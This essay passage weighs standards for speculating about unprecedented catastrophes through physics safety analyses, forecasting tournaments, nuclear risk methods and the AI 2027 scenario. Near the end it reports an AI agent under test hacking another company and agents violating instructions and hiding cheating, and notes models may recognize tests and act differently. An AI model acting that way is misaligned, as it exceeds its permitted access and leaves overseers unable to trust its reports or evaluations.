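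These standards do not guarantee a correct answer. Three cases from physics show how well they work when the evidence is much better than it is for nuclear war or superintelligence.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the war, Teller worried that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. In August 1946, Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos wrote up a calculation of the danger.

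They chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain. For example, they gave colliding nitrogen nuclei an effective target area of about two barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics), roughly the full size of the nuclei, although the area measured in related reactions peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They also considered whether hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean would increase the danger. Even with these assumptions, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin fell below three to one at the highest temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures, and other effects would remove more energy.

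The calculation does well on most of the standards. It has a clear mechanism, states its assumptions and compares them with measurements. It also does not overstate its conclusion, which is that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that more work is desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

Its weak point was a lack of independence, since Teller badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. But outsiders did raise questions, including Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist from another specialty, who warned before the 1946 Pacific tests that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea. That March, the physicist Hans Bethe discussed the danger for the public, calling the concern "very well taken" before examining the reactions (Bethe 1946). In 1979 two scientists at Livermore concluded that neither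 the air nor the oceans could sustain such an explosion. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains.

The 1946 paper was also late. Physicists had discussed the question before the first test, but the United States had exploded five atomic bombs by the time this calculation was written down, so even an excellent analysis could not have guided the decisions to explode them.

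### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

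The usual explanation is disputed. It holds that the designers counted on the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel but overlooked a reaction, and so failed to see how much the lithium-7 would add. Ord and colleagues use the test as their dramatic example of a flawed model, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also blames a misjudgment about the lithium fuel. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, state flatly that the lithium-7 explanation is false. Bates, Chadwick and three colleagues have also written a paper on the "puzzle" of the prediction, which Los Alamos National Laboratory lists beside another investigation of the surprise.

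Expert designers with a great deal at stake underestimated the yield by a factor of about two and a half. The fuel was new, so their prediction of 6 megatons was untested, and a plan that was safe only at that yield could be no more reliable than the prediction. They could have asked what would happen at 15 megatons without discovering the missing physics.

The prediction was for a device that physicists had designed and could partly test in the laboratory. Estimates about wars or superintelligences, which nobody has observed, should have wider margins of error. The lithium story is also a warning about explanations made afterwards. It was simple and plausible, and people writing about the dangers of error repeated it. The formula for model error does not depend on the story.

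### Collider safety

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider produces. They pointed out that those bodies still exist.

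A 1999 analysis used this to put the chance of disaster below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent. A mistake would leave the two-in-a-billion figure without support, though it would not necessarily mean a disaster.

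In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They repaired the argument by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

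The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with several layers of argument. Accepted physics implies that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, similar black holes made by cosmic rays should keep their electric charge and get trapped inside the Earth, which has survived them. If they lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each layer is there in case the one before it fails, which is the right response to model error. The argument also meets the standard of naming observations that would count against it, in this case a shortage of old, dense stars.

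Its independence was less satisfactory, because Mangano worked at CERN, which built the collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano also spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that as the overall risk, because even a one in a trillion chance that the argument is flawed makes the figure almost irrelevant.

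Ord and colleagues wanted more work done before the collider started. In a world of 6.5 billion people, a chance of about 1.5 in ten million of killing everyone amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 percent to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

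This may take the fear too seriously. A mistake in an argument for safety removes a reason for reassurance without creating a danger. The chance that a collider would destroy the Earth may already have been far below 0.15 percent before anyone wrote the safety report, because a disaster would require several unlikely ideas about physics to be true at once. Ord and colleagues are right that somebody should make this case explicitly, since we cannot tell from the formula alone whether the remaining risk is large.

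### Whether the standards exclude too much

A critic could object that standards strict enough to exclude bad speculation would exclude all speculation. Continental drift would have failed the requirement for a mechanism, since geologists had strong evidence that continents had moved long before they could explain how. The first nuclear winter paper used a crude model of the atmosphere. If funders had insisted on a mature theory, neither idea would have received much attention.

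The objection is sound if people must apply every standard in full before they may investigate anything. Suppose that a worthwhile piece of speculation has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the six standards at an early stage, a worthless one has a 30 percent chance, and the results are independent. Requiring all six would admit fewer than one in a thousand worthless pieces, but it would also reject about 74 percent of the worthwhile ones. Requiring at least four would admit 90 percent of the worthwhile pieces and 7 percent of the worthless ones.

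Whether a proposal should have to meet at least four standards or all six depends on what will be done if it passes. If there are 100 worthless proposals for each worthwhile one, about 11 percent of those that meet at least four standards will be worthwhile, compared with about 78 percent of those that meet all six. The lower figure may be good enough for a few months of research, but it is too low for a costly policy that is hard to reverse. Researchers can therefore require fewer standards at first and more as the proposed action becomes more expensive.

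Some failures to meet these standards should count more than others, so counting how many standards a work meets is not enough to judge it. A missing mechanism may be found later, as it was for continental drift. Distorted facts make a work misleading from the start, and further research cannot fix a work whose defenders will accept no observation as evidence against it.

Clearly labeled speculation can also be useful before it supports any forecast. The philosopher Grunwald argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology if the people offering it make clear what kind of knowledge it is, but would not call it applied ethics. Exploring how a superintelligence might behave can help researchers decide what to test, but a government cannot use it to estimate the chance that such a system will exist by 2035.

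Governments sometimes have to decide before anyone can meet the stricter standards. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. The need to decide does not make these estimates more accurate, but an official who acts on one can record which assumptions it depends on and choose measures that would do little damage if the estimate proved wrong.

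The same demands apply to people who say there is no danger. "It will probably be fine" is also speculation about an unprecedented event, and people often say it without giving a mechanism or listing their assumptions. Teller and his colleagues had to do both before their reassurance about the atmosphere deserved much confidence.

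## Procedures for disciplined speculation and their results

Standards help critics judge existing speculation. A procedure for speculating would be more useful, especially one with a track record. Researchers have tried several procedures on nuclear war and AI, and some of the results can now be compared with events.

### Writers and underwriters

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a procedure for estimating the harm that advanced AI might do. It combines the scenario writing of military planners with the work of insurance underwriters, who judge how likely a loss is and how large it would be.

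Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into events that have happened, events that people have imagined but never seen, and events that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on past cases looks only at what has happened, and may come to assume that nothing worse can. They call this the Lucretius problem, a term they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. Each round of their procedure should turn one unimagined catastrophe into an imagined one with a price attached:

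1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes one detailed scenario.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the scenario is in a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for catastrophes that have already occurred.
4. The agency combines all these figures into one estimate of the risk.
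5. It publishes the scenario and the figures.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the cycle repeats.

The scenario must name the actors and list their actions in order, without skipping a relevant step. Carpenter and colleagues also want it to include a point where somebody could have prevented the loss by acting differently, because a precaution might help there. In one of their examples, a terrorist gets technical help from an AI system. A company that watched for such requests could have alerted the security agencies.

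The underwriters who estimate the probability of each scenario are not the people who wrote it, so they can be skeptical of a frightening story and rate it as unlikely. This should help when writers become attached to their own stories. It may not help as much with the conjunction fallacy, since the forecasters in Istanbul overestimated the probability of a detailed scenario that they had not written.

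### What the estimate shows

The estimate is a sum of expected losses. For each kind of catastrophe, the underwriters supply a yearly rate, *λ*, and an average loss, *ξ*, and the agency multiplies the two:

Expected yearly loss = sum of *λ* × *ξ* for observed catastrophes + sum of *λ* × *ξ* for imagined ones

Carpenter and colleagues call this the process-knowable risk estimate, since it leaves out whatever nobody has imagined yet.

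Suppose a country has had eight large computer failures in 20 years, with an average loss of $50 million. That is 0.4 failures a year, so the expected loss based on history is $20 million a year. An agency then writes two scenarios for failures of a kind that has never occurred. Underwriters give one a 1 in 100 chance each year and a loss of $1 billion, which adds $10 million to the expected annual loss. They give the other a 1 in 500 chance each year and a loss of $10 billion, which adds $20 million. The new estimate is $50 million a year, $30 million more than the estimate based on history alone.

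Most people pick up some sense of new dangers without any formal procedure. To allow for this, Carpenter and colleagues suppose that a person who does not speculate still notices an imagined danger with probability *π*. That person's estimate falls short by an average of (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ* for each danger. If *π* is 0.3, the person counts $9 million of the $30 million and estimates a total of $29 million, which is $21 million too low.

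History also understates how much losses can vary from year to year. If all failures of a given kind cost the same, the standard deviation of annual losses is about $32 million for the observed failures alone and about $460 million with the two imagined ones included. A government deciding how much money to keep in reserve may care more about this variation than about the average.

But the comparison proves less than it seems to, because it measures the estimate from history against the new estimate rather than the true total. If the underwriters set both probabilities ten times too high, the imagined failures add only $3 million, and the true total is $23 million. The estimate from history is then $3 million too low, while the estimate from the procedure is $27 million too high.

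Carpenter and colleagues allow the underwriters to misjudge losses, but they assume that the errors average out to zero. Such errors add noise to the estimate but don't bias it. People who overrate vivid stories, however, would err mostly in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that someone who does not speculate can never estimate an imagined danger better than someone who does, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

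The paper addresses the worry that an alarmist scenario might look so costly that a regulator would ban or delay AI because of it. If the underwriters share the writers' alarm, the procedure can produce a mistaken ban, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the bad one. Carpenter and colleagues answer that experienced underwriters would correct the mistake. In their model, this works if the underwriters' errors about probability shrink as the imagined disaster grows. That assumption is convenient for their argument, and they offer no evidence for it.

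Other assumptions make the mathematics easier. One is that the scenarios do not overlap. If two writers described the same blackout in different words, the sum would count it twice. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that catastrophes occur at a steady average rate and that one does not change the chance of the next. They acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new weakness in software, and that a failed power grid can bring down financial markets too, but they think the model could be adjusted for this.

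A harder problem is that a misaligned AI might read the published scenarios and choose a harm that nobody had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would hide them from critics. They add that an analyst who has assessed many scenarios may grow overconfident and underestimate the risk from those nobody has imagined yet.

According to the model, the agency should keep writing scenarios as long as the next one's gain in accuracy, together with any precautions it suggests, is worth more than the cost of writing and pricing it. The gain over casual speculation is largest in the early rounds. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the full procedure and write that the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

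### The Treasury's hypothetical attack

Insurers already do part of this work. Under a federal terrorism insurance program, the US Treasury asks them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one request, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, Treasury describes a bomb that spreads radioactive material in downtown Atlanta. It specifies the time, place and area of contamination, and asks about property damage, business interruption and claims for injured workers.

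An insurer can work out much of the answer from its own records, which list the buildings and employers it covers in that area. The exercise shows that people can make a reasonable estimate of the losses from an unprecedented event if they know what would be exposed to it. But the Treasury supplied the event and asked only for the losses, not for the likelihood of such an attack, which insurers would have had the least evidence to estimate. For a loss of control over AI, nobody has a list of what would be exposed either.

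### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, mainly to obtain probabilities. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. The experts studied AI, nuclear war, biological threats or extinction risks in general.

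Rewarding people for a good forecast about the year 2100 is hard, and it is impossible if humanity is extinct by then. For questions beyond 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and those who predicted the others' forecasts best got the highest scores. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones.

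These were the median forecasts for 2100, from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) and an account of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
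| A catastrophe from any cause that kills more than a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |

The AI rows show the answers of about 30 AI experts. Extinction includes a fall in the human population below 5,000. The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The groups were closest on nuclear war.

Different expectations about whether powerful AI would arrive don't explain most of the gap. After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labor. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Under this shared assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

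They disagreed about whether such an AI would kill everyone. According to Hadshar, skeptics on the teams argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, and might need to succeed only once. Although their probability estimates differed by a factor of eight, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters.

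Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of debate did not materially change either side's views, although participants had a financial incentive to be persuasive. They think this makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong, than if people carefully weigh clues about the distant future. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

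The format may have been partly responsible. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and another had wanted to set up calls to find out why people disagreed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had also attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The figure of 3 percent may therefore reflect who signed up more than what AI researchers in general believe.

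The estimates may also partly reflect how the question was asked. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or firmer views. Even a much smaller effect could account for a gap of eight to one.

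Reciprocal scoring also has a weakness, because if everyone in a tournament shares a mistake, it rewards the people who best predict that mistake. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the danger, and the top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.088 percent. Their skill at predicting other forecasters doesn't show good judgment about the future. The superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

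### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) and summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Language models also did much better than expected on three standard tests. Across these four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

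The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields, so their better AI forecasts do not by themselves show that they understood technology better.

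Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

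Accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose views about extinction deserved more trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. Participants who had been accurate about 2024 and 2025 were as worried about 2100 as those who had been inaccurate.

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. The rule of no change did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The same rule gives an unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero every year, and its record will be perfect until the catastrophe occurs. Forecasters who lean toward "nothing will happen" can earn an excellent record on ordinary questions in the same way.

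Waiting will not settle the disagreement quickly either. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, and the AI experts put it at 0.02 percent. Suppose an outsider thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives through 2030, the outsider should raise the probability that the superforecasters are right only from 50 percent to 50.005 percent.

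Questions about AI progress will give the outsider more evidence, though mainly about how soon powerful systems will arrive. The next large batch will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, in the nine months to spring 2026, both groups on a later panel raised their expectations of AI's impact. But progress in AI is weak evidence about whether a system that could kill everyone would do so, and that was the larger part of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

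### Four ways to study the risk of nuclear war

If expert judgment is this unreliable, it makes sense to combine it with other methods. The physicist James Scouras edited a book on how to do this for nuclear war, *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), sponsored by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military. Scouras traces the project to conversations that began in 2008 with Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who wanted scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence could be expected to fail. Hellman's proposal eventually led to the study that Congress ordered from the National Academies.

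The book compares four methods of judging how likely a nuclear war is:

- Historical case studies examine past crises and accidents to find out how close they came to war.
- Expert elicitation collects the judgments of specialists through structured questions, much as the forecasting tournament did.
- Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a route to war into steps and estimates each of them. It carries the dangers of multiplying that apply to any long scenario.
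- Complex systems theory looks at how the parts of the nuclear standoff affect one another, so that a measure against one danger may increase another.

Case studies have done the most to change views of how a nuclear weapon might come to be used. During the Cold War, American planners concentrated on a deliberate surprise attack. Documents and testimony have since revealed many accidents and false alarms, which Scouras considers arguably more likely than such an attack to have led to the use of a nuclear weapon. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain reportedly told the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another senior officer talked him out of it. This became public only in 2002, too late to inform Cold War planning.

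In the opening chapter, Scouras declines to estimate the risk. Existing estimates include a survey of experts by Senator Richard Lugar and the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to disaster. Scouras finds that these estimates differ widely and that all are of doubtful validity because they are either intuitive or too simple. Scouras thinks precise and confident figures are impossible, but calls the task "too important to forgo". Scouras judges the attempt by whether it produces insights that help policymakers, and cites President Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything.

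This is a modest and fairly persuasive version of the indispensability defense, but it depends on who does the planning. Eisenhower was talking about people who plan together and then have to act together in an emergency. An official who only reads the summary of a risk study learns its conclusions but misses the benefit of working through the problem.

Scouras also objects to multiplying likelihood by consequences, which is how Carpenter and colleagues get their estimate. A 1 in 10 chance of a terrorist attack that would kill 100,000 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a war that would kill 100 million both give 10,000 expected deaths. Yet a country could recover from the attack but perhaps not from the war, and the two call for different precautions. Carpenter and colleagues partly meet this objection by estimating the spread of losses as well as the average.

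*Dark Speculation* also disagrees with Scouras about frequencies. Scouras considers it inappropriate to say that the world can expect, for example, two nuclear attacks per decade, because the first attack and the reaction to it would change the chance of another. The paper's model assumes that this chance would stay the same.

### A scenario with dates

Critics can check much of a story about the near future within a few years if its writers commit to dates, whereas a probability for the year 2100 gives them almost nothing to check that soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a dated scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job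 to surpassing humans at everything. The scenario then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending, and in one of them AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s.

AI 2027 calls predicting how superhuman AI would go "an impossible task," like predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, but an even larger departure from past cases. It gives two reasons for trying anyway. Working out the whole story made its authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Making concrete predictions and inviting others to state their disagreements would also let people see years later who had been right. The project offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

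*AI 2027* also points out that the US military plays through scenarios for a war over Taiwan. This supports the claim that scenarios help people notice things. It gives less support to *AI 2027* as a forecast, since officers can learn from a war game that never comes true, while *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". The promise that others can check the predictions is the better defense, because it opens the forecast to correction.

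AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, which is more preparation than most scenario writers do. Kokotajlo had also written a shorter scenario in August 2021 that correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million, though AI 2027 says it got many other things wrong. One earlier success is a thin track record, but it is more than Herman Kahn had.

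Some of AI 2027's claims about 2025 and 2026 were easy to check. It predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable in mid-2025, and that by early 2026 OpenBrain would be improving its algorithms 50 percent faster with AI than without it. In mid-2026, China would begin to merge its AI companies' research into a single national effort, and late that year 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington. AI 2027 described its predictions for these two years as much better grounded than the later ones, because they mostly extended existing trends. The later developments, it said, might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than predicted.

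### The authors' scores and revisions

Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published its own scores for the scenario and new forecasts that use two milestones. The first is an automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The second, more demanding milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has roughly when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

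| Date | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | 2027 is the most likely year for human-level AI, with median dates somewhat later |
| December 2025 | | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace | |
| April 2026 | | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | About 70–90% of the predicted pace | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
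| November 2026 | The speedup of AI research by AI is five months ahead of the scenario | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The group published its first scores in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). Averaging by category put progress at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions, which the AI Futures Project considered a worse method, put it at 75 percent. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low, mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of how large the effect had been to begin with, as one of them explained in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts. The same author wrote that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

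In August, the AI Futures Project also listed its misses. China had not merged its AI projects, and leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had predicted. The worst numerical error was in how much the public cares about AI, although the group suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this. But its estimate of how far Chinese companies would trail the American leader was close: it predicted about six months, and the gap was about seven.

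Kokotajlo's method is to write down a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then adjust its speed. At 75 percent of the original pace in *AI 2027*, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This is a sensible way to learn from a forecast that came true late, but using a single number for pace risks treating every difference as a delay. China, for example, has not nationalized its research. It may do so later or never, and a percentage does not show which. If the forecasters alone decide whether events are "roughly on track", almost any future could count as *AI 2027* at some speed.

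Outside scoring reduces that risk. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone unconnected to the authors, gives each prediction its own page, which lists the evidence for and against it and what would change its status.

The forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Revisions in both directions are not a fault in themselves, because forecasters who always revise in the same direction should have anticipated the next revision. But Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved by more than a year in about three months, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), so a government should not build a plan around any one of these dates.

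Critics had expected the scenario to fail more clearly. In January 2026, after the forecasts had moved to later dates, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarized a Guardian article about the change in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society.

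The forecasting company FutureSearch had made a more detailed criticism. Its forecasters studied the authors' models before publication, built their own versions and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures on the companies and government intervention to slow progress. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them at the time. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

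The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 10, 2026. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They had not expected this result, and they published it quickly, with a warning that their modeling might contain errors. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and at the low end the lead would shrink or disappear.

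The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. In his view, a plan should work whether the crucial events come by 2027 or later.

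Even if the scenario proved accurate about the speed of AI research, the catastrophe would remain untested. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the second ending as a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises as the first. Both endings follow from the same events in 2025 and 2026, so nobody can tell from those events which is more likely.

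## Whether the defense carries over to AI, and what policy it can support

Kahn defended studying a war that two countries had already armed themselves to fight. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and many of the people who warn about it work for the companies that might build one. Both differences affect how well Kahn's five premises hold for AI.

### The premises applied to AI

Kahn could show that thermonuclear war was a real possibility by pointing to the arsenals. The evidence for a catastrophic loss of control over AI is less direct. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and some current systems have done things their developers did not want. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing it, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom)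 Is Stupid*, an essay by two skeptics, adds that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating. The skeptics see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they still think AI carries real risks. Such an incident is a specific reason not to treat the danger as negligible, though a weaker one than the nuclear arsenals gave Kahn.

Physicists in 1962 knew roughly what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, so people mostly argued about whether anyone would use it. But people disagree about whether developers can build superintelligence, what it would try to do and whether anyone could stop it. Nuclear physics before the bomb may be a better comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and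 sketched the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because people rarely retell the dismissals that turned out to be right.

Developers affect the danger every few months when they decide what to train and release. But people could avoid losing control of a superintelligence if everyone declined to build one. Kahn's readers had no such option, because a country that gave up its bombs in 1962 would still have faced the other side's.

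People disagree about whether that option is realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues write that voluntary pauses cannot change the race between countries. Companies can slow down on their own, as OpenAI said it would in August 2026 while it overhauled its research and training systems after the hack. But one company's restraint does not bind the others, and it may not last. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that Anthropic itself had sped up.

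Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful company builds it first and 15 percent if the careless one does, or 10 percent overall. If the careful company drops out, the chance rises to 15 percent, so dropping out reduces the risk only if it gives the careless company enough time to bring its risk below 10 percent. In a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei makes the related argument that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. But every company can assume it is the careful one, and if they all do, they all keep building. The decision not to build is therefore mostly open to governments or to companies acting together.

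These choices rest on assumptions, just as nuclear plans did. No outsider in 1960 could read the assumptions behind SIOP-62, but some of the assumptions about AI are public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case that misalignment poses little danger into eight claims, one of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Some opponents of AI do not need such assumptions. A person who thinks no company should ever have the power that superintelligence would bring, even if the system were safe, is in much the same position as Kahn's pacifist.

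The biggest improvement over the nuclear case is in what people can learn by examining their assumptions. Researchers routinely change one condition and test an AI model again, as they did when they varied the stories in a model's training data. They can't run such experiments on how leaders behave in a nuclear war. The results may not carry over to a system that could defeat its developers, and some are less reliable than they look. The limitations Anthropic lists for its assessment include that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Recognizing a test could change a model's behavior, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a warhead.

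Tests of AI also become obsolete quickly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

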